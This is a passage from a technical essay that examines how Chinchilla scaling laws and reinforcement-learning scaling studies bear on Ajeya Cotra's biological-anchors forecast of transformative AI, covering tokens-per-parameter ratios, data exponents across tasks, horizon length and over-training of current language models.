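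How far the model can shrink depends on the performance it has to match. A smaller model can match a brain-sized model trained by the old rule, as the equal-loss example shows. But there is almost no room to shrink if the target is a brain-sized model trained to the Chinchilla ratio, because that model already uses close to the least compute needed to reach its loss. Any smaller model would need more compute to reach the same loss. A model less than about a seventh of the size could never reach it, even with unlimited data, because the penalty for its size alone would exceed the target loss.

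The best argument for Cotra's procedure starts from the supposition that people's abilities require something like 3e14 parameters, in the sense that no much smaller network could have them. The model then has to be that large, and it needs enough data to make use of its size. With any less data, a smaller network could have done as well, which contradicts the supposition. But this argument assumes a size and derives the standard of performance from it. Nobody has first identified the performance a transformative model needs and then found that it takes 3e14 parameters.

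nostalgebraist accepted both sides of the exchange. Chinchilla ought to bring the real date forward, for Kokotajlo's reason, and it delays the date in Cotra's framework, for Hilton's. Her method looks for the year in which developers can afford a model that takes as much compute to run as a brain, or, as nostalgebraist put it, it is always waiting for its "sufficiently expensive model". If models of a given size keep getting better, that doesn't lower the threshold.

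The remark is right about Chinchilla but too broad as a description of the framework. The perverse result appears only when an improvement works by giving each parameter more data. If better-chosen text halved the number of tokens each parameter needs, Cotra's formula would halve the compute. Her forecast also has a separate term for algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute requirement every year, whatever the source of the gain. An improvement like Chinchilla could have been counted in that term, which would have moved the date earlier.

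nostalgebraist attached one condition to the good news, which is that developers can find the extra text. The smaller model in the equal-loss example needs twice as many tokens as the larger one. A later essay by the same writer, which used the published constants, made the case that language models were running out of data. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling a replication attempt* lists it among the works that relied on the faulty fit. A shortage of text would still limit how far developers can trade parameters for data, but the corrected constants make that trade less valuable in the first place, so less is lost if the text isn't there.

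### Was the discovery better than expected?

Hilton replied to Kokotajlo that a forecast that already includes steady progress in algorithms should change only if progress is better than expected. Hilton thought Chinchilla would have to amount to several years of unexpected progress to offset the delay, and that it fell far short of this.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given performance fell. Its central estimate is a halving every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI's summary of the work values the Chinchilla law at 8 to 16 months of progress, compared with almost two years for the Transformer. At one halving every 8 months, Chinchilla cut the compute for a given performance by a factor of two to four.

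Cotra expected slower progress, with a halving every two years for the medium- and long-horizon anchors. Over the 18 months between her draft and the Chinchilla paper, that comes to a factor of 1.7. If Chinchilla had been the only advance in that time, progress would have exceeded her assumption by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4, which would bring her date forward by two to eleven months. Hilton was right that this is small compared with a delay of a few years.

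The Chinchilla result was one advance among others, and algorithms as a whole improved much faster than Cotra assumed. That is a good reason to move her forecast to an earlier date, but it has little to do with the ratio of tokens to parameters.

### Is the brain larger than it needs to be?

Some readers took Chinchilla as evidence about the brain itself. Doubling a model's training data takes the same compute as doubling its size, but animals face a different tradeoff. Doubling an animal's experience requires either a childhood twice as long, with more chances to die before reproducing, or senses and neurons that work twice as fast, while doubling its brain mostly requires more food. If experience is harder to increase than brain size, evolution should have produced brains larger than the compute-optimal size for the amount they learn from. A machine doesn't face those constraints, so a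 network well below brain size, trained for much longer, might match a person.

The premise that a larger brain and a longer childhood are separate burdens is plausible but uncertain. *Modelling provides clues to the evolution of human brain size*, a commentary on a paper in *Nature* by González-Forero and Gardner, describes how the brain stops growing by the age of ten, long before the body matures. Researchers have proposed that the energy used for brain growth delays the growth of the body, which leaves children small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer. If so, a larger brain also lengthens childhood, and the two burdens can't be cleanly separated.

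Applying the Chinchilla formula literally creates a bigger problem. A person who took in three tokens of language every second for thirty years, or about 1e9 seconds, would get 3e9 tokens. For a network with 3e14 parameters, this is about one token for every 100,000 parameters, and under the corrected formula nearly all of the network's reducible loss would come from lack of data. A model with 900 million parameters, trained on 21 billion tokens, would do just as well. That model is smaller than the largest one Kaplan and colleagues trained in 2020, and nobody thinks such a model matches a person. So either brains learn by a better method than Transformers do, or they learn from far more than words.

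If we count all sensory input rather than just words, the brain has enough data. The senses deliver something like 1e7 bits per second, or 1e16 bits over thirty years. That is about 33 bits for each of 3e14 parameters, not far from Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. This count is more than six orders of magnitude higher than the word count, and the scaling laws don't determine which is right for a brain, because a "data point" in those laws is whatever unit the experimenters chose.

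Gwern (2024), in *Scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized*, accepts that brains are very large for the amount of data they learn from, but draws the opposite lesson. The essay proposes that people generalise well from little data because their brains are so large, and that developers have been wrong to concentrate on smaller networks trained on more text. If that is correct, a small network trained for longer would match a person on familiar material but lack a person's ability to handle unfamiliar material.

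A commenter on the essay objected that, under the Chinchilla formula, giving a compute-optimal model infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed for the same loss by only about a factor of ten. (The corrected constants give a factor of seven.) People, the commenter said, seem to need between a thousand and a million times less data than language models. The commenter also doubted that evolution explains the difference by supplying a trained network at birth, since the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes and couldn't store that many parameters.

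Gwern replied that the Chinchilla law covers one narrow way of training, which DeepMind chose to save compute. Researchers trying to save data have already made training about ten times more data-efficient by combining several models, repeating the data and penalising large parameter values more heavily. This reply seems right, and it weakens both sides' arguments, because if the law doesn't describe learners like the brain, it can't show either that size doesn't help them or that the brain is too big.

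A more modest argument for large networks is that they learn more from each new example. In the Chinchilla formula, this is true of models with equal loss, but only because the smaller model has already seen more data and returns to data diminish. In the equal-loss example with corrected constants, the model with 3e14 parameters gains 2.8 times as much from its next token as the one with 1.1e14. But it also uses 2.8 times as much compute to process that token, so the two improve at almost exactly the same rate per FLOP.

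The advantage therefore exists when examples are scarce, but not when compute is the constraint. It would matter for an AI that had to learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of experience. In 2020 Cotra thought a transformative model would need that ability. By 2022 she thought it probably wouldn't, because automating AI research might be enough to transform the world, and a model could do that with skills it had learned inefficiently in advance. She also expected this narrower task to need an appreciably smaller model. That year her median date moved from about 2050 to about 2040, and the less demanding task was one of the main reasons. She therefore reduced the parameter count, as Kokotajlo had suggested, but she did so because of the task rather than scaling laws.

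### A correction to 2020 or progress since then?

Cotra's model has four components, which Scott Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*: the compute needed with 2020 algorithms, algorithmic progress, the price of compute, and spending. The Chinchilla result could go into either of the first two, with opposite effects on the forecast.

The Chinchilla result, published in March 2022, could count as a correction or as progress. If it is a correction, large Transformers had needed about 20 tokens per parameter all along and Cotra's rule was too low, so the requirement for 2020 goes up and the forecast gets longer. If it is progress, developers in 2020 didn't yet know how to reach a given loss with as little compute as they could in 2022, so the requirement for 2020 stays the same, and the requirement for later years falls once the discovery is made.

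Each treatment is consistent if the forecaster sticks to it. It is a mistake to raise the 2020 requirement because of Chinchilla and then apply a rate of algorithmic progress that includes Chinchilla's savings. Those savings came from training smaller models, so they don't apply to a forecast that requires a brain-sized model. On Ho and colleagues' figures, this error makes the requirement two to four times too low. The forecast is then nine to seventeen months too early at the growth rates Cotra assumed, or four to seven months too early at the faster growth of the 2020s.

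Ho and colleagues measured the rate of decline in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and an unknown part of that decline came from needing smaller models. Cotra's framework requires the rate of decline in the compute needed to train a model of fixed size to its full potential. Forecasters who put the measured rate into her model are therefore mixing a fixed-performance target with a fixed-size one, even if they handle Chinchilla correctly.

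Extending the historical rate into the future can cause a larger distortion. Suppose a forecaster observes that algorithms made compute three times as productive each year for five years, and that Chinchilla contributed a factor of two to four over that period. Without Chinchilla, the yearly improvement is a factor of 2.3 to 2.6. Over the next ten years, the higher rate overstates progress by a factor of 4 to 16 if no comparable discovery follows. One may well follow, since every record of progress consists of one-time discoveries. Leaving out only the famous ones would make the rate too low. But a forecaster who has already counted Chinchilla as a correction also has to remove it from the historical rate, to avoid counting it twice.

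Chinchilla's value also depends on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching from Kaplan's compute-optimal split to DeepMind's yields a 3.7-fold gain for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3e22 FLOP. They used the published constants, and the corrected ones reduce the gain to 2.4-fold. Both figures are within the range implied by Epoch AI's 8 to 16 months. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers had followed Kaplan's split exactly, but concede that it is unclear how many did.

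In Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain over Kaplan's split grows as about C^0.51 for large training runs, because Kaplan's split gets steadily worse as compute budgets rise. They cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the gain doubles every year without any new discovery. There is no gain over a model that already follows the Chinchilla law. They conclude that a rate of algorithmic progress means little unless one states which older method it is measured against.

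Cotra's forecast used her own data rule, not Kaplan's compute-optimal split, so her rule is the older method to compare with the best split. At 1.2e30 FLOP, the compute for the brain-sized model in the equal-loss example, Kaplan's split would give a model with 3e16 parameters trained on only 6 trillion tokens. Switching from Kaplan's split to the best split would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1,800 with the corrected constants, or about 12,000 with the published ones. Switching from Cotra's rule, with the higher coefficient, reduces it by a factor of 1.3.

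## Do the exponents measured on text hold for games, images and other tasks?

In the tasks measured so far, the exponents are roughly the same as for text. In games and images, as in text, the best model size grows as a power of the compute budget. That power is near a half in the more careful measurements, so data should grow roughly in proportion to model size. The coefficient, however, differs between tasks. A model can need hundreds or thousands of times as much experience in one task as a model of the same size needs in another, and nobody has a reliable way to predict the ratio.

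### One rule for every task

Cotra's formula uses the same coefficient and exponent for all tasks, so differences between tasks enter only through H, the effective horizon length. In her video-game example, she kept the coefficient and exponent unchanged and set H to one hour. Fitting them to the game-playing systems of the time would have changed her results by about a factor of ten.

H is the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has improved it. A long wait for feedback raises H, and so do rare or noisy rewards. Part of the assumption is therefore true by definition, because a forecaster can always assign a higher H to a task that turns out to need more data. Experiments can still test whether the exponent is the same across tasks, and whether the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the wait for feedback.

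### Images, mathematics and board games

Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI provided some of the earliest evidence in 2020, when they extended Kaplan's experiments to images, video and mathematics problems. Epoch AI cites their work as showing that the same kind of scaling law fits many types of data. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the allocation exponent was 0.65, not far from Kaplan's 0.73 for text.

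Henighan and colleagues used methods similar to Kaplan's, so the two sets of results may agree because they share the same error. This weakens what looked at the time like support for a single exponent. DeepMind later put the exponent for text at 0.50, and *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* treats this revision and the similar methods as reasons to suspect the 2020 figures for other kinds of data too.

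*Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) cites a 2017 study in which Hestness and colleagues compared translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They found that how fast error falls depends strongly on the task, while the design of the network mostly changes the coefficient. This is compatible with a common data exponent α, because the exponents that varied were loss exponents, p and q in the Chinchilla formula, and α is their ratio. If a harder task lowers both by the same proportion, α stays the same.

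Researchers also found scaling laws in board games. Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, on Hex, and Neumann and Gros (2022) did the same for Connect Four and Pentago. They measured strength with Elo, the chess rating system, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Over a certain range, Elo rose by a constant amount each time compute doubled. In Hex, a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the time. A compute exponent alone doesn't determine how to divide compute between a bigger network and more games.

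### A measure of progress for games

Most video games have only a score, with no loss or Elo rating, and scores rise unevenly as an agent improves. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that awards one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The scoring system therefore puts bends in the curve of score against compute, and no simple formula fits it.

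They avoided this problem by measuring performance in units of compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to the same average score. If an agent scores 12, and a smaller model can reach 12 with 1e15 FLOP, the least of any model in the family, then the agent's intrinsic performance is 1e15 FLOP, however much compute its own training took. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this number as long as the agents stay in the same order.

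With this measure, learning curves that had looked irregular followed a formula much like Kaplan's for text:

I^-β = (N_c/N)^p + (D_c/D)^q

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of interactions (steps at which the agent sees the game and acts). N_c and D_c are fitted constants. On the best path, intrinsic performance equals compute by definition, so 1/β must equal 1/p + 1/q. The rest of the algebra is the same as for text, so the allocation exponent is again q/(p + q) and the data exponent is p/q.

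Intrinsic performance is defined in terms of compute, so it can't be used to predict what score a larger compute budget would achieve. It can only show how to divide a budget between model size and training data, which is what Cotra's data rule requires.

### The exponents Hilton and colleagues measured

Hilton and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, in three settings. The first was Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. They used three of the games (CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot), each in an easy and a hard mode. The second was a one-on-one version of the battle game Dota 2, on which they trained agents for up to 83 billion interactions. The third was a toy task with an adjustable horizon, in which the agent names handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection.

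| Task | Allocation exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Text, Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Text, Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Images of 32 by 32 pixels, Henighan and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Procgen, wider networks | 0.40 to 0.65 | 1.50 to 0.53 |
| Procgen, deeper networks | 0.50 to 0.63 | 1.00 to 0.58 |
| Dota 2, one-on-one | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| MNIST, horizon of 1 step | 0.80 | 0.25 |
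| MNIST, horizon of 256 steps | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Both values for text fall within the range of these exponents, and Cotra's 0.8 is well inside it. Taken literally, these exponents would make the data rule almost useless for her purpose. Going from a million parameters, a typical size in these experiments, to her 3e14 multiplies the data by about 130 if the exponent is 0.25 and by about 5 trillion if it is 1.5. Those results differ by more than ten orders of magnitude, a wider range than all three of her horizon bands cover together.

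Hilton and colleagues warn against taking the exponents literally, mainly because of how they set the learning rate. They judged it too expensive to train a separate model for each compute budget, so they took the results for smaller budgets from partway through long runs, as Kaplan had. They looked for a learning rate schedule that worked well at many budgets, but concede that this may not have been enough.

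Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 for text was too high, more because of how Kaplan counted parameters than because of the schedule. Hilton and colleagues count parameters in a similar way. For Dota 2, they leave out the layer that encodes the game state, and their smallest network has just 512 parameters by this count. Their Dota 2 exponent of 0.76 could therefore be too high as well, though nobody seems to have checked. It also rests on a single run for each model size.

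The MNIST exponents have a different weakness, because they come from an agent trained mostly on repeated images, whereas DeepMind's language models trained mostly on new text. The agent trained on 33.5 million digits drawn from a set of 60,000, so it saw each image about 560 times.

Procgen is the best guide of the three. Making a game harder had no obvious effect on its exponent, and the exponents for a game's easy and hard modes tended to be closer to each other than to those of other games. Hilton and colleagues suggest that this is because a large part of learning to play is learning to recognise what is on the screen, and the two modes look alike.

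### Would careful measurement give 0.5 everywhere?

Hilton and colleagues raise the possibility that the allocation exponent is about 0.5 in every domain and that the spread in the table is measurement error. They found their own results inconclusive on this.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri et al., 2021) gives a theoretical argument that the allocation exponent should be the same across tasks. If a network is learning a smooth function over some range of inputs, extra data gives it more closely spaced examples, and extra parameters let it represent finer detail between them. Either way, the error shrinks at a rate that depends on how many independent ways the inputs can vary. Inputs that vary in more ways slow both improvements equally. The loss exponents therefore differ from task to task, as Hestness and colleagues found, but their ratio stays at 1, which keeps the allocation exponent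 at a half. The argument assumes a fixed function and a fixed kind of input, so it may not apply to an agent in a game, which changes what it sees as it improves.

The Procgen results fit the conjecture better than their range suggests. The six allocation exponents for wider networks average 0.48, and the six for deeper networks average 0.54. In CoinRun the agent either gets the coin or doesn't, so Hilton and colleagues could also use the ratio of failures to successes as a natural measure of performance. This moved the exponents from 0.46 and 0.43 to 0.53 and 0.48. Because the shift involved no new training runs, it gives some idea of how much of the spread is noise.

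Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the best test so far in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They studied StarPilot and Craftax, a game of exploration, fighting and survival, and corrected most of the problems Hilton and colleagues had listed. Zheng's team worked out how the best batch size and learning rate change with compute, trained separate models for each compute budget, let the learning rate fall to zero by the end of each run, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. They then used DeepMind's fixed-budget method to find the best model size for each budget.

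They used a version of Elo for single-player games instead of intrinsic performance. Each pair of agents plays the same set of levels, and the agent that scores higher on a level counts as the winner. Unlike intrinsic performance, Elo can predict performance at larger budgets, and it did so better than the raw score, especially in Craftax.

The allocation exponents were 0.44 for StarPilot and 0.43 for Craftax. Zheng and colleagues measure model size by the FLOP a model uses on each frame of the game, so the corresponding data exponents, 1.27 and 1.33, relate the number of frames to FLOP per frame rather than parameters. For networks that differ only in width, FLOP per frame and parameter count grow at nearly the same rate.

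StarPilot appears in both studies. Hilton and colleagues varied the model's width and got exponents of 0.65 and 0.54 for the game's two modes. The exponent fell with careful measurement, as it had for text, but the two studies also used different learning algorithms, so measurement may not explain the whole drop.

The evidence from StarPilot and Craftax fits an exponent a little below 0.50, but it doesn't rule out exactly 0.50. Over the hundredfold range of compute that Zheng and colleagues used for the fit, the best model size would grow only 32% more with an exponent of 0.50 than with 0.44. When they tested their fitted law at ten times more compute, it overestimated the best size for StarPilot by 31%, so an error of that size is ordinary. But an overestimate is evidence for a lower exponent, and in Craftax the same test was off by only 3%.

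The conjecture therefore looks approximately right, and much better than it did in 2023. This supports using a data exponent of about 1 in Cotra's rule for games as well as text, though the true exponent is perhaps more likely to be higher than lower. Even a small error would matter at brain size, because scaling from a billion parameters to 3e14 with an exponent of 1.3 requires 44 times as much data as with an exponent of 1.

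### How much the coefficient varies

Hilton and colleagues found much larger differences in the coefficient, which they considered too large to be explained by their methods. They estimated that a model has to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than a model of the same size does on MNIST with a horizon of one step. For comparison, Henighan and colleagues had found that images need about 20 times as much training as text.

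Their fitted equations give the number of interactions per parameter, the equivalent for games of Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. The figures below are for a model with 100,000 parameters. That size is within the fitted range for every task here except text, and the Chinchilla ratio for text is the same at every size.

| Task | Data per parameter | Training FLOP per parameter for each interaction or token |
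|---|---|---|
| Text, Chinchilla law | 20 | 6 |
| MNIST, horizon of 1 step | 110 | 24 |
| Procgen, wider networks | 190 to 1,700 | 2,100 |
| Dota 2 | 690,000 | 8 |

The number of interactions is about 6,000 times larger for Dota 2 than for MNIST. The published factor of 2,000 is smaller because it compares compute, and the MNIST set-up uses three times as much compute per parameter on each interaction.

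Cotra would attribute that factor to the horizon, and its size is about right. She gave OpenAI's earlier Dota system a two-minute horizon, which contains roughly 1,000 to 3,600 interactions if an agent acts 8 to 30 times a second. This is encouraging for her approach, but she chose that horizon for the full five-a-side game, and the factor depends on model size.

The Procgen results are less encouraging. Hilton and colleagues trained those agents with a setting that makes the algorithm consider rewards over about 2,000 steps, yet the agents needed only 2 to 15 times as many interactions per parameter as the one-step MNIST agent. Hilton and colleagues point out that the setting is only an upper limit on the horizon, which depends on how long rewards lag behind the actions the agent is currently learning. They speculate that this lag grows during training, as the agent masters skills that are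 rewarded quickly and moves on to those rewarded later. If so, H changes during training on the same game, and a forecaster can't determine it from the settings.

Zheng and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They used the same discount setting for both of their games and found almost the same exponent. But by their fitted laws, a network that uses 5e7 FLOP per frame should train on about 110 million frames of StarPilot and about 80 billion frames of Craftax, roughly 700 times as many. Some of the difference may come from the networks, since the StarPilot agent sees pixels and the Craftax agent gets a symbolic description of the map. Either way, the results are close to Cotra's assumption that the exponent is the same across tasks and only the multiplier changes.

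How researchers measure model size can also distort the coefficient. When Hilton and colleagues made their Procgen networks deeper instead of wider, the best model size seemed far smaller. They traced this to a final layer they had not counted, which held 16% to 90% of the parameters but did at most 2% of the computation. When they measured size in FLOP per forward pass, the results for deeper and wider networks agreed much better. They suggest that this may be the better measure whenever networks differ greatly in computation per parameter.

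If data requirements depend on computation per pass rather than parameter count, Cotra's very uncertain step from the brain's processing speed to a parameter count matters much less. The genome anchor would also lose its low data requirement, which comes entirely from its small parameter count, and its network would need about as much data as an ordinary brain-sized one. The evidence that data requirements depend on computation comes from one set of small game-playing networks, so it is only a reason to doubt the genome anchor.

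A larger network doesn't make up for a high coefficient. When Hilton and colleagues extended their formula for the hard mode of StarPilot to an infinitely wide network, they found that this network would need about half as many interactions as their largest one to reach the same score. It would still need 18 million interactions to average 20 points, about 10,000 times as many as a person playing a slowed-down version. That comparison is unfair because people can already see when they start playing. For Dota 2, where the agent doesn't have to learn to see, they put the gap at 100 to 1,000 times. These figures are evidence against the idea that people learn quickly simply because their brains are large, at least for networks trained from scratch.

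Hilton and colleagues also accounted for the compute needed to run the game itself. If the game uses far less compute per step than the model, the exponent doesn't change. Cotra ignores the game's compute, which is safe for a brain-sized model unless the simulated world needs about as much compute as a brain. In that case, the total roughly doubles.

### What a longer horizon adds

Cotra assumes that training data is proportional to H. When a reader asked why, she agreed that the form of the relationship was uncertain, but predicted that clean artificial cases would show proportionality. For example, she expected that inserting a blank frame between every two frames of a video game would double the training compute.

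The MNIST task is an artificial case of this kind. At each step the agent sees a random digit and gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. Its answer has no effect on the next digit, so the ideal algorithm would credit each answer only with its own reward. Hilton and colleagues made the algorithm credit each answer with later rewards too, giving them less weight the later they came, over a horizon of h steps, which they varied from 1 to 256. A longer horizon mixes the useful signal with the results of later, unrelated answers, while the digits stay just as easy to recognise.

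The variance of each update then has two parts. One comes from the task and doesn't depend on h. The other comes from the unrelated rewards and is proportional to h + 1/h − 2, which is zero when h is 1 and close to h when h is large. An algorithm can cancel extra variance by averaging over more examples, and twice the variance takes twice the examples. The data needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore be

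D = A + B·h

where A is the amount the task would need with immediate feedback and B is the extra amount for each step of horizon. Both depend on the network and on the target accuracy.

To check this, Hilton and colleagues counted the interactions each network needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts closely followed a straight line for most horizons, but the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the count fell as h rose. They think a problem with their settings caused this.

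When h is large, A becomes negligible and doubling the horizon doubles the data needed at every model size. This doubles the coefficient and leaves the exponent unchanged, as Cotra assumed. The measured allocation exponent, however, fell from 0.80 to 0.66 as the horizon grew. Hilton and colleagues think the figures for long horizons are too low, because the larger networks hadn't trained for long enough at those horizons to become the most efficient choice at any budget.

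When h is small, the fixed part A dominates, and a longer horizon adds little compute. Under their fitted equations, raising the horizon from 1 to 256 multiplies the efficient training compute by about 2.5 for a network of 100,000 parameters and by about 5 for a network of a million. If compute were strictly proportional to the horizon, it would increase by a factor of 256.

Hilton and colleagues write that the horizon result "validates and refines" Cotra's biological anchors analysis, since the data needed does eventually grow in proportion to the horizon, but only once the fixed part is negligible. They don't know whether any realistic task has reached that point. If learning some skill with immediate feedback took as much data as a million steps of horizon would add, Cotra's medium-horizon version of the task would need at most about twice as much training as the short-horizon version.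 Her median estimate rises a thousandfold or more between the two.

Their toy task leaves out several things that could increase the amount of training needed. In most real tasks, an agent's actions affect what happens next, and it may have to explore for a long time before it finds any reward. Hilton and colleagues isolated the delay and didn't study rare or noisy rewards, which Cotra's H also has to cover. They note that these could change the exponent as well as the coefficient if their effect varies over training. They also advise forecasters that, because the framework extrapolates so far, it is unusually sensitive to the exponent, which is hard to measure precisely.

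### Why the horizon of a real task is hard to estimate

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* argues that even if the exponent is exactly 1 for every task, so that data grows in proportion to parameters, a forecaster still has to know the coefficient for a transformative task, and that neither way of finding it works well.

One way to find out is to fit a scaling law to the task itself. This takes many training runs and careful tuning, and even OpenAI's experts got the exponent for text wrong. Few organisations could do it, and only for tasks and training methods that already exist.

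The other way is to reason from how long feedback takes. Balancing a pole on your hand gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months or years, which suggests that learning to run a company needs up to eight orders of magnitude more data. This is probably a large overestimate, because the learner gets useful feedback from meetings, sales calls and weekly accounts long before the company succeeds or fails. But nobody knows how to divide the job into short tasks or how much each one matters.

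The essay's conclusion, which it calls weak, is that in practice forecasters can't use horizon length to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. It suggests keeping Cotra's broad spread of horizons and perhaps leaning towards the short end, because developers have repeatedly turned long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones, as they did with pretraining on text.

The experiments on particular games support the essay's view that it is hard to predict how much data a task needs from its description. Few people would have guessed that Craftax needs hundreds of times as many frames as StarPilot, or that games with a 2,000-step reward setting need only a few times as much data as naming digits. Prediction may be easier within one family of tasks. Zheng and colleagues note that Jones found a regular relationship between the size of a Hex board and the scaling law for playing on it.

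### Where more compute doesn't follow the trend

Cotra's formula assumes that more data always improves performance at a predictable rate, which isn't true of some reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues compared two networks in Craftax at several compute budgets. The larger network performed better at 1e14 FLOP, worse at 3e14 and better again at 1e15.

They attribute this to the agent replacing one skill with another. It first learned to fight enemies, which earns easy rewards. Then it discovered the dungeon, which earns more. The door on the first level is always open, so the agent didn't need to fight and stopped doing so. Because the network was swapping skills rather than adding them, it could reuse its existing capacity instead of needing more. The smaller network then had the advantage, because it could be trained on more of the game for the same compute. In the agents' records,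 success at entering the dungeon rose as success at fighting fell, which supports this account.

From this, Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary environments, though their conclusion only suggests that no single law may cover them all. The milder claim fits their evidence better. Across the whole range, their law for Craftax still predicted the best model size at 1e18 FLOP almost exactly. They used it to train an agent at 1e19 FLOP that scored 54.0%, while the previous best published result was 20.6%. But a forecaster who measured Craftax only between 1e14 and 3e14 FLOP would have concluded that bigger budgets call for smaller networks. Training for a transformative task would involve many skills competing within the network, so reversals like this could be common, and a law from small runs could mislead in either direction.

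A long horizon can also stop progress. In 2025, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* examined offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Even with datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual, many existing methods levelled off well below the best possible performance, and the paper identifies the horizon as the main cause. Cotra's formula assumes that a long horizon increases the computation needed for training but that enough data will always make training succeed. For these methods, even the largest datasets tested were not enough. Shortening the horizon helped, as the title indicates, and Cotra had expected developers to find ways of doing that.

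Reinforcement learning now matters most as a later stage of training for language models, which changes the question of how to split compute between model size and training steps. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. For the same compute, larger models generally did better and learned more efficiently. The advantage shrank at the top of the range, where the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion one because it could complete more training steps.

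These results don't give a data exponent comparable to the others. The models had already learned from enormous amounts of text, so the new training didn't have to set all their parameters from scratch, and a bigger model started out knowing more. Zheng and colleagues add that other recent studies of this stage focus on quantities specific to it, such as how many answers a model should attempt for each question. No one has published an exponent that could be used to estimate how much of this later training a brain-sized model would need.

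## Which tokens-per-parameter figure fits the models trained now?

Developers now train language models on about 25 to 1,900 tokens per parameter, but many aren't aiming for the ratio that makes the best use of training compute. Recent estimates of that ratio run from about 5 to 110. Twenty is still a reasonable figure for models of today's sizes, but there is much less evidence that it holds at Cotra's 3e14 parameters.

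### The length of the extrapolation

DeepMind's fits span less than 3 OOM in model size, up to 16 billion parameters, and a brain-sized model is 4.3 OOM above that limit. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 1.1e31 FLOP, which is 9.6 OOM more than the biggest budget in DeepMind's fixed-budget experiments, 3e21 FLOP.

Small errors in the exponent grow large between 16 billion parameters and brain size. If the data exponent α is 1.1 instead of 1, a fixed tokens-per-parameter ratio that is right at 16 billion parameters underestimates the data needed at brain size by a factor of 2.7. Published exponents differ by more than 0.1. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (Shuai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares its own allocation exponent of 0.464 with several others, including 0.524 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These imply data exponents of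 1.16 and 0.91. Two forecasters who agreed on 20 tokens per parameter at 16 billion parameters, but used different exponents from this list, could arrive at 92 and 8 tokens per parameter at brain size.

Meta has tested the extrapolation a little further. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a law fitted to models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on budgets of up to 1e22 FLOP. Extended to 3.8e25 FLOP, the law gives an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Meta then trained a flagship model of about that size. But Cotra's model is about 750 times larger, and a single run can't show whether another ratio would have worked better.

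### Why developers train past the optimum

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter. Over-training, which means giving a model far more data than the compute-optimal split recommends, has become common. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, among models anyone can download, the ratio of training data to active parameters (the ones a model uses on each token) has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had reached about 400 tokens per parameter, or 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Some big models stay much closer to that ratio. Epoch AI's table *training tokens per parameter* gives 96 for Qwen2-72B and 26 for the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4.

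Developers over-train because small models take less compute to run. According to the loss formula with the corrected constants, a model with 34 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens would match the loss of Llama 3 8B with less than a fifth of the training compute. But running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the larger model would need about four times as much compute for each token it processes. After about 11 trillion tokens, the smaller model has used less compute in total, including training, and a widely used model processes far more tokens than that.

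*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) added running costs to the Chinchilla calculation and concluded that anyone expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer. The team trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But they also found that formulas fitted only to models with ordinary ratios overestimate how much extra tokens help at extreme ratios. The model that matches Llama 3 8B in quality therefore probably has somewhat fewer than 34 billion parameters.

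None of this refutes the Chinchilla law, which says how to reach the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute and leaves out what happens afterwards. Its loss formula even describes over-trained models fairly well. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, rewrote it in terms of compute C and the number of tokens per parameter M, assuming that p and q are equal:

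L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^-η)·C^-η

Here η is half of p, and a and b are constants (this a is not the allocation exponent). Changing M changes the term in brackets but not the power of C. Models trained at 640 tokens per parameter should therefore improve with compute at the same rate as models trained at 20, but need a fixed multiple of the compute to reach the same loss. Gadre and colleagues' results on three collections of text fit this pattern. From small experiments, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute as those experiments.

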